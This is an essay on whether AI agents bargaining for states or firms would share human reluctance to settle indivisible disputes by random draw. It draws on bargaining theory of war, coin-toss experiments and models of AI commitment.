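# Whether AI delegates inherit human principals' aversion to settling disputes by chance

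## What is a settlement by chance, and why might an AI delegate treat it differently?

A settlement by chance is an agreement to let a random draw decide who gets a disputed thing. The draw, or lottery, may be a coin toss at even odds or a weighted lottery, in which the parties agree beforehand on unequal chances. Such settlements suit indivisible stakes, which are things that lose most of their value when shared, or that the parties treat that way, such as a throne or a holy place.

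States, firms and political groups bargain through other people. The principal is the state, firm, group or person with a stake in the outcome. The delegate bargains for the principal and may be a diplomat, a lawyer or an AI agent, which is a program that acts on someone's behalf with little supervision. Most current AI agents run on language models, AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text. The audience is the voters, members, shareholders or superiors who can reward or punish a bargainer for the outcome or for the way the bargainer reached it. Accountability is the bargainer's duty to justify their conduct to the audience.

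AI delegates already close small deals. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents represented both sides in a week-long classified market among the company's staff. They completed 186 transactions worth just over $4,000, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*. Such agents vary in how much freedom they have. *Choose Your Agent* (2026), an experiment in which people traded chips with optional AI help, distinguishes a delegate, which acts without the user's veto, from an adviser, whose recommendation the user can revise, and a coach, which comments on the user's own plan. Diplomats and lawyers usually have less freedom than this kind of delegate. They work within a mandate, the limits within which a delegate may agree to terms without asking again.

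### A site that two states cannot share

Suppose that two states, A and B, both claim a hilltop shrine and that neither will accept half of it. The site is worth 100 to each. If they fight, each side loses 20 whether or not it wins, and both know that A has a 60% chance of winning. The expected value of fighting is therefore 0.6 × 100 − 20 = 40 for A and 0.4 × 100 − 20 = 20 for B. Their combined expected value is 60, which is 40 less than the site is worth.

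Without a draw, the only peaceful outcomes are that A or B takes the whole site, and the side left with nothing would rather fight. Fighting is worth 40 to A and 20 to B. A binding draw that A wins with probability q is worth 100q to A and 100(1 − q) to B. A prefers the draw to fighting when q is above 40%, and B prefers it when q is below 80%, so both prefer a draw at any odds in between.

| Outcome | Average payoff to A | Average payoff to B |
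|---|---|---|
| Fight | 40 | 20 |
| Site goes to A outright | 100 | 0 |
| Site goes to B outright | 0 | 100 |
| Draw, 50% for A | 50 | 50 |
| Draw, 60% for A | 60 | 40 |

A fair coin works here only because the two sides are fairly close in strength. If A won 80% of fights, fighting would be worth 60 to A and nothing to B, and A would have good reason to turn down a fair coin. The two sides would then need a lottery that gave A more than a 60% chance of winning.

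The example adapts one from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995), which shaped much of the later bargaining theory of war. In Fearon's example, two parties bargain over $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30. His model treats war as a costly lottery. If a state refuses a draw because it will not leave a shrine to chance, and then fights, chance still decides who gets the shrine, and the state also loses 20 by fighting.

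Aversion to chance means refusing a draw that is better in expectation than the alternative, because it is a draw. It differs from risk aversion, which means preferring a certain amount to a gamble with the same average payoff (a sure 60, say, to a 60% chance of 100). Risk aversion cannot explain why A would refuse the 60% draw and fight. The draw leaves A with 100 or 0, while the fight leaves it with 80 or −20 at the same odds. A ends up with 20 more from the draw whether it wins or loses, so it should take the draw whatever its attitude to risk. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, makes the general point that a costless lottery with the same chances as the war is better than the war even for states that like risk. Attitudes to risk can shift the ends of the 40–80% range, where the draw and the fight offer different odds, but the 60% draw stays within it.

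A refusal can also come from disagreement about who would win. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 60% and B puts its own at 90%. With a stake of 100 and fighting costs of 20 each, A values the fight at 40 and B values it at 70, so no draw can give both sides more than they expect from fighting. With these costs, both sides can prefer a draw only if their estimates add up to less than 140%. Fearon counts this kind of disagreement among the main rational causes of war, since each side has private information about its strength and a motive to exaggerate it. A test of whether a bargainer dislikes chance therefore has to fix the odds first and make sure that both sides believe them.

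### Why politics seldom uses draws

Elster (1987) observed in *Taming Chance* that lotteries have virtually no role in modern politics beyond breaking ties. In earlier times, Athens chose its council and almost all its officials by lot, and fourteenth-century Florence filled its city government every two months by drawing names from bags of approved candidates. Elster thinks the hope of a later turn kept many Florentines from making trouble. Florence is only a partial precedent for a draw for the shrine, because the loser of that draw has no later turn to hope for.

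Fearon doubts that most disputes between states are truly indivisible, because they have many parts and states can pay one another. In the example, A could keep the shrine and pay B anything between 20 and 60, and both would do better than by fighting. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it. Even where a dispute allows only two outcomes, the parties could alternate or draw lots. Fearon notes that Mafia dons have apparently avoided costly wars by using lotteries to share out construction contracts among families. He concludes that issues that lead to war may often be indivisible in effect, but that the cause "lies in domestic political and other mechanisms" and not in the issues themselves. One of his cases is the quarrel over which prince should take the Spanish throne, which set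 off the Franco-Prussian War. Alternating kings would have let both sides have a turn, but it would have violated so many conventions that no government could have carried it through at home. Another case is territory, which rulers traded more easily in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries than after nationalism had taken hold.

These cases make the claim plausible but don't test it, because in none of them did leaders turn down an offer to settle by chance. Later work that Powell cites lends the claim similar support. Goddard argues that whether territory appears indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it while they bargain. Hassner argues that disputed land comes to look indivisible as the dispute drags on.

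Powell himself thinks the main obstacle is that the parties lack commitment, an arrangement that makes a party carry out an agreement even when it would later prefer not to. There is always an agreement that both sides prefer to fighting, even over an indivisible stake. However complicated a fight may be, each side has some probability of getting the site, and some value is lost. If A wins with probability p and fighting destroys a fraction d of the site, fighting is worth p(1 − d) to A, while a lottery at the same odds is worth p. B gains from the lottery in the same way. Powell compares the commitment problem to a contract dispute that goes to binding arbitration. Arbitration saves both companies the cost of a lawsuit, but it has little to offer if the loser can go to court afterwards.

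The shrine example shows why a draw needs enforcement. If B loses the 60% draw, it has nothing, but a fight is still worth 20 to it, so it fights. A would also fight if it lost, because a fight is worth 40 to it. Without enforcement, then, the winner of the draw still faces a fight, and the draw is worth exactly what the fight was worth. If the site could be divided, a split would be more stable, because with 60 parts to A and 40 to B, each side would hold more than it could expect from fighting. A draw leaves one side with nothing, so it depends much more on enforcement than a compromise does. An outside guarantor could enforce the result by imposing a penalty for breach of more than 20 on B and more than 40 on A. Quick possession might also work, if the winner could fortify the site until the loser's chance in a fight fell to 20% or lower, when the loser would no longer gain by attacking.

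Powell and Fearon disagree less than they seem to. Fearon had already seen that a random allocation could create intermediate bargains, and he asked what stops leaders from using one. I think commitment problems are the better answer for sovereign states, which have no court above them.

 Put plainly, where no court stands above the parties, the commitment problem is enough by itself to explain why they do not draw lots.

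It explains less about disputes inside a state. A court that decides which parent gets custody of a child could enforce a coin toss as easily as a judgment. Elster argues that courts still keep looking for evidence of which parent is fitter, even when the search harms the child more than a better answer could help. He reports a partial exception from Danish inheritance law, which assigned an object by lottery when several heirs wanted it. A court could hold the heirs to the result, and they didn't have to answer to voters.

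Elster gives several reasons why people avoid lotteries even where the case for them is good. Some concern people's preferences. People want reasons for what they do, dislike visible arbitrariness, and keep looking for a reason until they find one. In earlier centuries they could find a reason of sorts by reading the result of a lottery as God's will. Other reasons concern what happens to the person who chose the lottery. A commander who picks his plan of attack by coin toss, so that the enemy can't predict it, may face harsh criticism if the attack fails, and so he may choose the safest plan instead. A party who accepted a coin toss before knowing the result may protest afterward that nobody gave him a fair hearing. Elster calls these explanations closely related and offers them partly as conjecture. Which explanation is correct may not matter much for a human politician, who refuses the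 lottery in every case, but it matters a great deal when someone else does the bargaining.

### What could pass from a principal to an AI delegate

Put an AI delegate in the place of A's foreign minister, and let B offer a binding draw that gives A a 60% chance.

On one view, the delegate refuses to settle by chance, as the minister would have. It works from the principal's instructions, and the minister still has to defend the result in parliament. A government that expects an outcry over losing a shrine by drawing lots will tell its delegate not to agree to a draw. The delegate's training may also make it more likely to refuse, since a language model learns from text whose authors mostly shared the human preference for deciding by reasons rather than by lot.

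On the other view, the delegate accepts the draw. It has no seat to lose and no voters of its own. It can work out that the draw yields 20 more than the fight, win or lose, and unless someone has told it otherwise, it has no reason to pick the worse gamble. A principal might even delegate in order to get a settlement that no politician could propose.

Much of the disagreement depends on why the minister refuses. She may dislike chance for its own sake, even with nobody watching. She may fear that an audience would punish her. Or she may have no legal authority to stake national territory on a random draw, whatever she or the voters think of it.

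An AI delegate inherits a distaste for settling disputes by chance only if training or instructions put it there. The relevant evidence comes from people and language models choosing privately between a draw and a plainly worse option, when the odds are known and the result is binding. Coin-toss experiments provide some of this evidence for people. If a model understands the numbers, has no instructions about method and answers to no one, but still turns down the 60% draw, such a distaste is the most likely explanation.

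The blame penalty is different because it can survive delegation even if the delegate has no attitude to chance at all. This penalty is the extra harm a bargainer suffers by losing a random draw rather than a fight. If it is large enough, fighting is better for the minister even though it leaves the state as a whole worse off. If voters blame her for what her delegate signed, she still has the same reason to forbid a draw. Experiments that hold the stakes and odds fixed and vary who is watching are relevant here, as are studies of whom people blame when an AI system's decision turns out badly. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that AI agents bargain differently when the user takes part and must consent to the deal.

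The evidence for a limit on authority is mostly legal. Constitutions, company rules and the terms of a mandate determine who can bind whom, and a minister who has no power to stake the shrine on a draw cannot give that power to an AI delegate. A decision is legitimate when those affected accept that the right body made it in the right way. Legitimacy has features of both a limit and a penalty, because even a lawful draw may bring punishment from people who think parliament should have decided.

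The three can be hard to tell apart from outside. A minister who fears blame can write a ban on draws into the delegate's mandate, and the penalty then looks like a limit on authority. Lifting the ban is a useful test, because a delegate that accepts a draw as soon as the principal expressly permits one had no strong taste against it. A delegate's statements about its own limits are weaker evidence. Negotiators have long tried to force concessions by claiming that they lack the authority to change a position. Pan and colleagues treat that claim as a bargaining tactic, so an AI delegate that says it is not allowed to accept a draw may be bargaining.

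## Do people dislike chance itself, or having to answer for it?

When a minister refuses to draw lots for the shrine, we cannot tell from the refusal alone whether she dislikes chance or fears her voters. The difference matters because an AI delegate would acquire each motive in a different way. Experiments on people can partly separate the two, because researchers can offer a coin flip to someone who holds no office and will not have to answer for the decision.

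### Two patients and one place in intensive care

Keren and Teigen (2010), in *Decisions by coin toss*, ran ten experiments, most of them with students in the Netherlands, on whether people will toss a coin when they have no reason left to prefer one option. In the main scenario, a small hospital has one free place in intensive care and two crash victims who will die without it, a 69-year-old woman and the 32-year-old man who caused the crash. One doctor favours the woman because the man was at fault, and another favours the man because he has more years to live. A third doctor thinks the two arguments are equally strong.

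Keren and Teigen asked one group of students which doctor they agreed with, and 59% chose the third, who saw no stronger case for either patient. For a second group, the third doctor added that flipping a coin was the best solution. Only 17% of this group said the hospital should flip a coin, and the rest picked a patient. If the two groups were alike, at least 42% of students would see no stronger case for either patient and still reject the coin.

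The gap shrank when less was at stake. In a second medical case, two men needed the same kidney. One was younger, and the other was more likely to survive the operation. Two lower-stakes cases involved the order of names on a scientific article and a choice between a play and a concert.

| Scenario | Judged the reasons equally strong | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Place in intensive care | 59% | 17% |
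| Kidney | 53% | 26% |
| First author of an article | 42% | 30% |
| Play or concert | 42% | 52% |

In the two milder cases the differences were small enough to be accidents of sampling.

Elster's suggestion that people keep looking for a reason until they find one explains some of this. When Keren and Teigen described the first two doctors as too strong-minded to give way, the share choosing the coin rose from 23% to 48%. In another version, where the third doctor asked whether anyone had a better idea, it was 40%. Deadlocked bargaining resembles these versions more than the original, so the original probably overstates how many people would refuse a coin there. But hope of a better reason cannot be the whole explanation. Keren and Teigen also replaced the patients with two middle-aged women and gave no information that could favour either. Students who read this version first rated the coin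 at 3.0 on a scale from 0 (completely unacceptable) to 10, close to the 3.3 for the original pair. The rating reached 5.5 only among students who had just read the original story and could compare the two.

Keren and Teigen's subtitle describes the coin as "inappropriate but fair", but "fair" needs a qualification. When asked for the fairest course in the intensive care case, 36% named the coin, although 76% of a comparison group thought the arguments for the two patients were equally fair. When the options were a coin, a nurse drawing a name, a random room number and a nurse simply choosing, 39% ranked the coin fairest, more than any other method. People seem to regard a coin as a fair way to randomise, but many doubt that it is fair to randomise when deciding who lives.

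Changing the wording had a larger effect than any change to the story. When the option was a coin toss, 30% chose it, compared with 67% when it was "a random device". That 67% matched the share who thought the reasons equally strong. When the option was to give both patients an equal chance, 78% chose it. Some of those people may not have had a lottery in mind, but "a random device" is hard to read any other way. Much of the apparent dislike of chance is therefore a dislike of the coin. Keren and Teigen think that an abstract description draws attention to the aim of treating people equally, while a concrete one draws attention to the act of tossing. A government could announce a draw in abstract terms, but somebody would still have to perform it, probably in front of cameras.

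People also liked the coin more when they distrusted the person who would otherwise decide. In the kidney case, the coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 once students learned that the doctor was a distant relative of one of the patients.

These results show that many people dislike deciding by coin, but they are weak evidence about bargaining for three reasons. First, the students lose nothing by refusing the coin. One patient lives whether the doctors toss or choose, so a student who picks the woman gives up no lives and no money, whereas refusing the draw for the shrine means paying for a war. Second, the patients never agree to the toss, but a settlement by chance needs the consent of both sides. Third, the students imagine being a doctor who decides which patient lives and will have to explain the choice to a family, so accountability is already part of the scenario. In the milder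 cases, two authors or two friends are settling their own affairs, so there is less accountability as well as less at stake, and either change could explain the trend in the table.

Keren and Teigen mention a further experiment, then unpublished, in which a doctor tosses a coin to choose between two treatments for a single cancer patient. Students disliked that too. With only one patient, unfairness between people cannot explain the reaction. It is equally consistent with a dislike of coin tosses themselves and with the view that a doctor owes the patient a reason.

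### When refusing the coin costs money

*Parity Promotes Peace* (Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields, 2014) tested whether people would agree to a coin flip when refusing could cost them money. Pairs of anonymous students at an American university competed for an indivisible prize of 100 francs, a laboratory currency, worth $4. Each could bid between 0 and 100 francs, and both lost their bids whoever won. A computer then drew the winner, with odds that depended on the bids and on a strength the researchers had assigned to each player. In half of the sessions, the two players could first agree to a fair, binding coin flip instead. If either refused, they bid for the prize. Each student played 15 rounds against one partner, then swapped roles and played 15 more against another.

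Suppose the players have strengths a₁ and a₂ and bid e₁ and e₂, and player 1 wins with probability a₁e₁/(a₁e₁ + a₂e₂). Each player should raise the bid until one more franc adds only one franc of expected winnings. Both players should therefore bid the same amount, 100a₁a₂/(a₁ + a₂)². Player 1 then wins with probability p = a₁/(a₁ + a₂), and the contest is worth 100p² francs to player 1 after subtracting the bid. The coin is worth 50 francs, so a player should prefer to fight only when p² is more than one half, which means a chance of winning above about 71%.

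In the near-equal pairs the chances were 60% and 40%, so fighting was worth 36 francs to the stronger player and 16 to the weaker, and both should have taken the coin. In the very unequal pairs the chances were 80% and 20%, so fighting was worth 64 francs to the stronger player and 4 to the weaker, and the stronger player should always have refused the coin.

| Share of rounds | Near-equal pairs | Very unequal pairs |
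|---|---|---|
| Stronger player refused the coin | 33% | 60% |
| Weaker player refused the coin | 13% | 6% |
| Pair fought | 40% | 63% |
| Pair should have fought, in theory | 0% | 100% |

A dislike of chance should be easiest to see among the weaker players, because they had little other reason to refuse the coin flip. They refused it in 13% of rounds in the near-equal pairs and 6% in the very unequal ones. When a fight followed, they earned on average about 7 francs and 1 franc respectively, while the coin flip was worth 50, so refusing lost them more than 40 francs on average. Some refusals may have been slips or experiments with a new tactic. Even if all of them came from a dislike of chance, that dislike rarely outweighed a loss of that size.

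The stronger players in the near-equal pairs refused the coin more often, in a third of rounds, and each refusal that led to a fight cost them about 18 francs. They may have disliked leaving the outcome to a coin, resented even odds when they had the upper hand, or simply enjoyed competing. The experiment offered only a fair coin. A draw that gave the stronger player a 60% chance would have helped to tell these reasons apart, because it would have matched that player's chances in the contest and saved the bids. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields attributed much of the deviation from theory to weak incentives, because the stronger player had only 14 francs at stake in the choice, compared with 34 or more for the weaker.

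In the very unequal pairs, the stronger players agreed to the coin in 40% of rounds, although fighting would have earned them about 12 francs more. An aversion to chance cannot explain this. They may have thought an equal chance was fair, disliked the waste of a fight, or wanted to stay on good terms with a partner they would meet again in the next round. They chose to fight more often as the rounds went on.

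Overall, the coin raised a pair's combined earnings from 45 to 76 francs a round when the players were near-equal, and from 55 to 76 when they were very unequal. One reason so many players accepted the coin is that refusing it did not avoid chance, since the contest also ended with the computer drawing a winner. Players who refused got a lottery whose odds they could influence by spending money, which is also what war gives a state in Fearon's model. On this point, the experiment resembles the shrine case more closely than the hospital case does. It is less informative about disputes where the alternative to a draw is a reasoned verdict, such as a judge's ruling on custody.

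### A coin flip that the loser could ignore

A binding rule may make people seem more willing to accept a coin flip than they are, because they have little reason to object to a result they can't reverse, however much they resent losing. A second experiment, reported in the working paper *Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution* (Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues, 2013), removed the rule. The coin awarded the prize provisionally, and each player then chose whether to accept the result. If either refused, they fought over the prize in the same kind of contest, this time with equal strengths. In theory, each player would then bid 25 francs and expect to come out 25 ahead. Standard theory therefore predicts that no loser would accept the coin flip, since accepting meant giving up that expected gain for nothing.

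The 198 students each kept one partner for 30 rounds. Some pairs saw the flip whether or not they asked. Others saw it only if both partners asked, either free or for 5 francs each. The figures cover rounds 5 to 29, leaving out the unsettled early rounds and the last one.

| How the flip came about | Both players asked for it | Loser accepted the result | Pair fought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed, free | no choice | 58% | 46% |
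| On request, free | 71% | 61% | 59% |
| On request, 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 80% |

Winners accepted the coin's result at least 95% of the time, and a few people made most of the rejections among them. More than half of the losers also accepted the result, even though they could have profited by ignoring it. This suggests that most losers did not find it repugnant to lose by chance.

Losers who had paid for the flip accepted it most often. Kimbrough and colleagues think the payment worked as a signal, since players who meant to ignore a bad result had little reason to spend 5 francs on a flip. They found less support for the idea that a flip is more legitimate when the parties choose it, because losers who had asked for a free flip accepted it no more readily than losers who had it forced on them. But the price also kept most pairs from using the flip, so the costly version produced the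 most fights. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (2015) draw the same conclusions in the journal article of the same title.

Refusing to flip the coin did not always mean preferring to fight. Five pairs in the costly version never flipped during the rounds analysed, yet each pair together earned more than 90 francs a round, more than they could have made by paying for the coin and honouring the result. They must have kept their bids very low, so they were either running an almost free lottery or, if they alternated, taking turns. Both are peaceful ways to share an indivisible prize, so counting only coin flips would wrongly class these pairs as hostile to compromise.

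Someone who loses one of 30 flips can expect to win about half of the others, and has a partner whose goodwill is worth keeping. Acceptance rates from a repeated game therefore probably overstate how readily the loser of a single large draw, such as the one for the shrine, would accept the result.

### People who choose the coin

Some people seek out a random result. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, studied applications to German universities through a central clearinghouse. Applicants had to submit several ranked lists of universities, any of which could decide their place. An applicant who prefers one university to another should normally rank them in the same order on every list. On the most conservative count, which excluded cases with a strategic explanation, 14% submitted contradictory rankings, so the process rather than their own ranking determined where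 they went. The researchers estimate that at least one in five of these applicants ended up at a university they liked less than another they could have attended.

The clearinghouse's procedure was complicated, and Dwenger and colleagues accept that some applicants may have misunderstood it. They therefore ran simpler experiments, mostly in large undergraduate lectures, with shopping vouchers of similar value. In one, students chose twice between the same two vouchers, knowing that a random draw would decide which choice counted, and 28% chose a different voucher each time. In another, students could ask for a random pick, and 53% did. Students who were indifferent between the vouchers might have done either of these things, so the figures alone are weak evidence that students preferred chance. But a control group that chose only once leaned more heavily towards one voucher, which suggests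 that some of the switching was deliberate. Dwenger and colleagues also cite experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva in which a significant share of participants paid for a coin flip between two lotteries.

Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2018) explain this preference for chance as responsibility aversion. A person who picks a university or a voucher may later discover that the other one was better and feel responsible. If a coin made the choice, the person can blame the coin. In their model, someone averse to responsibility weighs the expected value of each option as usual but also dislikes any choice that is likely to look wrong in hindsight. Such a person can prefer a coin flip to either of the options it selects between, which standard expected utility theory rules out. In the published article, they cautiously call the applicants' choices consistent with coin flipping.

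This looks like the opposite of the hospital scenario, where responsibility seems to make people avoid the coin. The difference may be who can complain. An applicant who leaves a university place to chance faces only her own regret, which the coin relieves. But when a doctor leaves a patient's life to chance, the patient's family sees the toss itself as a decision the doctor must defend. Keren and Teigen similarly note that people who flip a coin can still feel responsible for having flipped it, and may be legally accountable for the outcome.

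It follows that having someone else flip the coin should be attractive. An older experiment by Beattie, Baron, Hershey and Spranca, which Keren and Teigen describe, supports this. Participants imagined that they were trustees of an estate and had to give an antique piano to one of two daughters. 63% preferred that an acquaintance flip a coin for it, and 29% preferred to decide for themselves. The piano was indivisible and the daughters had equal claims, so the case resembles the shrine on a smaller scale. Most participants did not object to a lottery run by someone else. Whether an AI delegate could give a principal the same relief depends on whom people blame for its decisions.

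### Deciding for other people

Jaffé, Douneva and Greifeneder (2020), in *Solve the dilemma by spinning a penny?*, come closest to comparing private choices with choices that others may judge. They asked Swiss students to describe a difficult decision they were facing, and encouraged 106 of them to flip a virtual coin. The students did not have to follow the result. The idea was that someone disappointed by it would learn something about what they wanted. Even so, 57% declined to flip. The share was 45% among students whose decision affected only themselves and 71% among those whose decision affected other people.

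The difference of 26 percentage points fits the idea that people avoid coins because they may have to explain themselves. Jaffé and colleagues suggest accountability as a likely reason, but they did not test it. Nobody assigned the students to decide alone or for others, decisions that affect other people may also be more serious or more complicated, and each group had only about fifty members. Even among students deciding about their own lives, with nobody else affected and a coin they could overrule, 45% did not want to flip it. Their reluctance looks more like a dislike of chance itself, or at least a strong sense that serious choices call for reasons.

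People also appear more willing to flip a coin in imagined choices than they are in real ones. In a later study by the same researchers, participants put the chance that they would flip a coin at 32% for invented choices, such as between films or hotels. For a real decision of their own, their willingness to use any random aid averaged 17%. People might therefore be more reluctant in a real hospital than they were in Keren and Teigen's imaginary one.

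Officials who toss coins are sometimes punished for it. Keren and Teigen recount that the Michigan Supreme Court publicly reprimanded a judge for damaging public trust in the courts after he flipped a coin to decide where two girls would spend Christmas. A New York judge was censured for tossing a coin to choose between a 20-day and a 30-day jail sentence. His critics objected to the coin toss itself and did not claim that either sentence was wrong, which makes the case a clear example of a blame penalty. In Switzerland, Oberholzer-Gee, Bohnet and Frey asked a large representative sample how the country should choose a site for nuclear waste, and only 26% found a lottery acceptable. Respondents preferred negotiation, a decision that needed parliament's approval, or even a decision by foreign experts.

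An audience can also demand a lottery. After a shipwreck in 1841, sailors threw passengers out of an overcrowded lifeboat, and an American court held that they should have chosen the victims by lot. In the kidney experiment, too, participants found the coin toss more acceptable when the doctor was related to one of the patients. Dwenger and colleagues cite a textbook example in which a mother has one treat and two children. She would rather give it to one of them but tosses a coin, which spares her from showing which child she prefers. An official who expects to be accused of favouritism may find a lottery easier to defend than a choice.

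Studies of people who bargain on behalf of others also find mixed effects of accountability. Carnevale, Pruitt and Britton (1979) found that negotiators whose constituents could watch them relied more on pressure than unobserved negotiators did, and reached agreements worth less to the two sides combined. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt (1984) found that accountability to constituents made negotiators more contentious and lowered joint gains when they expected no further dealings with the other side, but raised joint gains when they expected to cooperate with the other negotiator later.

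Accountable negotiators plausibly do more of whatever they think their principals will reward. If they don't expect to deal with the other side again, they assume this is toughness. When the relationship will continue, a good working agreement is easier to defend to their principals. Pan and colleagues have since studied a related question with AI agents.

Neither study offered the negotiators a lottery, so their results apply to the shrine dispute only by inference. Both concerned bargaining over several issues at once, where a tough negotiator holds out for better terms and a flexible one looks for trades. Accepting a lottery doesn't clearly count as tough or flexible. A negotiator who accepts one has not conceded the shrine, and may have a better chance of getting it than she would through war. But she gives up being seen to fight for it, and if her audience cares about that, accountability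 will make her more likely to refuse. It would make her more likely to accept if her audience thought a lottery was the honourable way out, as those who consulted the oracle at Delphi may have thought. Kimbrough, Sheremeta and Shields describe the oracle's answers as effectively random, and suggest that Greek cities of roughly equal strength used them to avoid wars.

### How much each explanation accounts for

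None of these experiments varied both the audience and what people lost by refusing at the same time, so it is a matter of judgment how much of the aversion comes from disliking chance and how much from having to answer for it. The students who would not flip a coin over their own affairs suggest that people do dislike chance itself, but this dislike seems easy to overcome. Anonymous players who stood to lose more than 40 francs out of 100 refused a binding coin in about one round in ten, and many people asked for a random pick when little depended on it. A dislike of that strength could tip a decision between equally good options, but it seems unlikely to send a state to war if no one had to answer for the draw. On this evidence, having to answer for the draw probably explains more of the refusals by politicians and officials than dislike of chance does.

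The main weakness in the evidence for that conclusion is that the stakes were either small or imaginary. One of the real-money experiments used a prize worth $4 and paid out only four of its 30 rounds, and the other used a prize worth $1. The experiments with lives at stake used imaginary scenarios. Keren and Teigen found that people grow more willing to toss a coin as the stakes fall, so Kimbrough's players may have accepted it because the prize was trivial, not because nobody was watching. If so, a person making a momentous choice alone would refuse the coin about as often as a minister does. Jaffé and colleagues found almost no correlation between how important people considered their real decision and how willing they were to use chance, but most of the decisions were important, so this is only weak evidence that the stakes don't matter.

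Disliking chance and having to answer for using it are also connected, because voters who punish a minister for drawing lots do so out of their own dislike of the idea. Each voter may dislike it only mildly. In the laboratory, a player with a mild dislike accepts the coin toss because refusing costs the player money. A voter who condemns a lottery for the shrine loses almost nothing by doing so, while the minister may lose her office. A mild dislike shared by millions of people can therefore strictly prohibit their representatives from using chance, including some who would have no objection to a coin toss if they were bargaining for themselves.

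## Would an AI with no audience accept a lottery?

If politicians refuse to settle disputes by lottery mainly because they have to answer for it, an AI delegate that answers to nobody should be easier to persuade to accept one. The best theoretical case for this comes from research on conflict between AI systems. In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) ask why artificial general intelligences (AGIs), meaning AI systems with broadly human abilities, might fight when some agreement would leave all of them better off. They start from Fearon's causes of war but treat indivisibility differently. In their view, an indivisible stake makes rational agents fight only if they cannot randomise or cannot commit to the result. A rational agent here is one that chooses whatever has the highest expected value by its own standards.

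Clifton and colleagues use the example of two countries that dispute a holy site, which is almost the shrine dispute, and they reach much the same conclusion as Powell. They add that advanced AI systems may be much better than people at making binding commitments. If so, the main obstacle to a lottery between states would matter less to AI systems. Their list of causes does not include a dislike of chance.

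### How two bargainers could bind themselves to a draw

The argument uses a theorem about two-player games from *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010). In the paper's model, each player can hand its decision to a commitment device, which is anything that fixes in advance how the player will act, and which can respond to the other player's device. In one example, each spouse in a divorce can hire a tough lawyer, who always fights, or a flexible lawyer, who cooperates with other flexible lawyers and fights everyone else. If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, neither gains by switching, because the other side's lawyer would then fight. The couple settle, although each would have fought if neither had a lawyer.

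Some disputes also need a random draw. In a game that Kalai and colleagues call fight-or-relinquish, each player gets 2 if both fight. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If neither fights, both get nothing. Fighting is better for each player whatever the other does, and no fixed pair of choices gives both more than 2. But if the players bind themselves to a fair draw to decide who gives way, each gets 5 on average.

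According to the theorem, a rich enough set of devices lets two players reach any average payoffs possible in the game, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone. These outcomes are equilibria, so neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Nobody has to use a device. In the shrine dispute, where the fight is worth 40 to A and 20 to B, one agreement the devices could carry out is a 60% draw worth 60 to A and 40 to B.

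The players can run the draw without a third party. Each submits a description of the draw, a random number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action, without seeing what the other has submitted. If the two descriptions match, the devices add the numbers and drop any whole-number part. Suppose both sides agree that A gets the shrine when the result is below 0.6, and A picks 0.35 while B picks 0.80. The sum is 1.15, which leaves 0.15, so A gets the shrine. Neither side can tilt the odds, because the result is random as long as either number is. If the descriptions differ, both sides take their fallback action, which here is to fight. Kalai and colleagues suggest a simpler version for even odds, in a dispute such as child custody. Each parent seals a 1 or a 2 in an envelope, and one parent wins if the numbers match and the other if they differ.

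The theorem shows that a draw can be stable, but not that the players will choose one. Fighting is also an equilibrium, as are draws at many different odds, so the players have to settle on the same draw. Kalai and colleagues think this fairly likely if the players can talk first. DiGiovanni (2026), in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, is less willing to assume it. Better commitment can cause fights as well as prevent them, because in his model even AI agents with perfectly credible commitments can lock in incompatible demands. A might commit to refusing any draw that gives it less than a 70% chance, while B commits to refusing anything less than 50% for itself. Each side would have accepted the other's demand on its own, but the two demands add up to 120%, so they fight.

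The theorem also assumes that each player knows the other's payoffs, so it does not cover cases where A and B disagree about who would win. Clifton and colleagues describe a solution in which one side reveals its strength and the two then hold a "costless lottery" that this side wins with the same probability as it would win a war. Because revealing its strength might also expose a secret weapon, it does so only if the other side commits not to exploit the secret. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) prove a similar theorem in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* for agents that can reveal information on such conditions. An AI system might do this by letting the other side inspect a copy of it. This helps less when the AI is only a delegate, because a copy of A's negotiator contains whatever information the negotiator has about A's army but cannot prove that the army exists.

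A draw is useful in all these cases because neither side would agree to lose outright. An arbitrator who could award the shrine directly would not need a draw. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) argues that a rational arbitrator cannot strictly prefer a secret coin flip to awarding an item directly, but could prefer a public flip if the parties care about procedure. People can also object to deciding by chance and punish whoever agreed to a coin flip.

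### How much blame a draw can bear

Adding a blame penalty to the shrine example shows how much such punishment could matter. Suppose a bargainer who loses the draw suffers a penalty of K, in the same units as the shrine's value of 100, and that losing a fight brings no such penalty. The figures below are only illustrative. They assume that the draw binds both sides and that both bargainers face the same K and are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average payoffs.

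If A wins the draw with probability q, A's bargainer prefers it to the fight when

100q − K(1 − q) ≥ 40, or q ≥ (40 + K)/(100 + K).

B's bargainer prefers it when

100(1 − q) − Kq ≥ 20, or q ≤ 80/(100 + K).

Some value of q satisfies both conditions only if K is at most 40. A draw always has exactly one loser, so it costs the two bargainers K in total, while a fight costs them 40 in total.

Now suppose the penalty for a human minister is 50, and both sides send AI delegates that count all, half or none of it.

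| Penalty the delegates count | Lowest chance A accepts | Highest chance B allows | Draws both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it (50) | 60% | 53% | None |
| Half of it (25) | 52% | 64% | 52–64% |
| None of it | 40% | 80% | 40–80% |

A draw can become possible even if AI delegates care about blame. In this example, it is enough for both delegates to count at most four-fifths of the penalty.

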